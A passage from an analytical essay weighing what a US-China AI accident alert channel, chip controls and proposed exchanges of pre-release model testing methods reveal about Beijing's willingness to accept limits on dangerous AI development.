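The mixed view fits the evidence best, but it is also the easiest to fit. The alert channel does little to show which of the four readings is right, because Beijing had a reason to accept it under each. A frightened regime would get early warning of an American accident, and a competitive one would get some information about American models. The trade setting is also weak evidence for the leverage reading, because Washington had put its treasury secretary in charge too, and the two governments may have used the channel that was already working.

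The test is especially weak on whether China would accept limits, because no public evidence suggests that the United States asked for any. The Center for American Progress had urged American officials to ask Beijing directly whether it was open to ways of slowing the most dangerous AI development. On 8 September, before the talks began, Bessent said a pause was impossible "because the Chinese won't pause". He may be right, but no published account shows that he asked them.

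US chip controls would make it hard to interpret a Chinese refusal to restrict AI models. Beijing might be indifferent to the danger, or unwilling to give up anything while it was behind. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told The Straits Times in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that farm trade was much easier to advance than AI or semiconductor controls. China would give up less by exchanging methods for testing models before release, and Bessent has already said he expects such an exchange. If Chinese officials shared results from their own companies' models, including bad results, a desire for leverage alone would not easily explain it.
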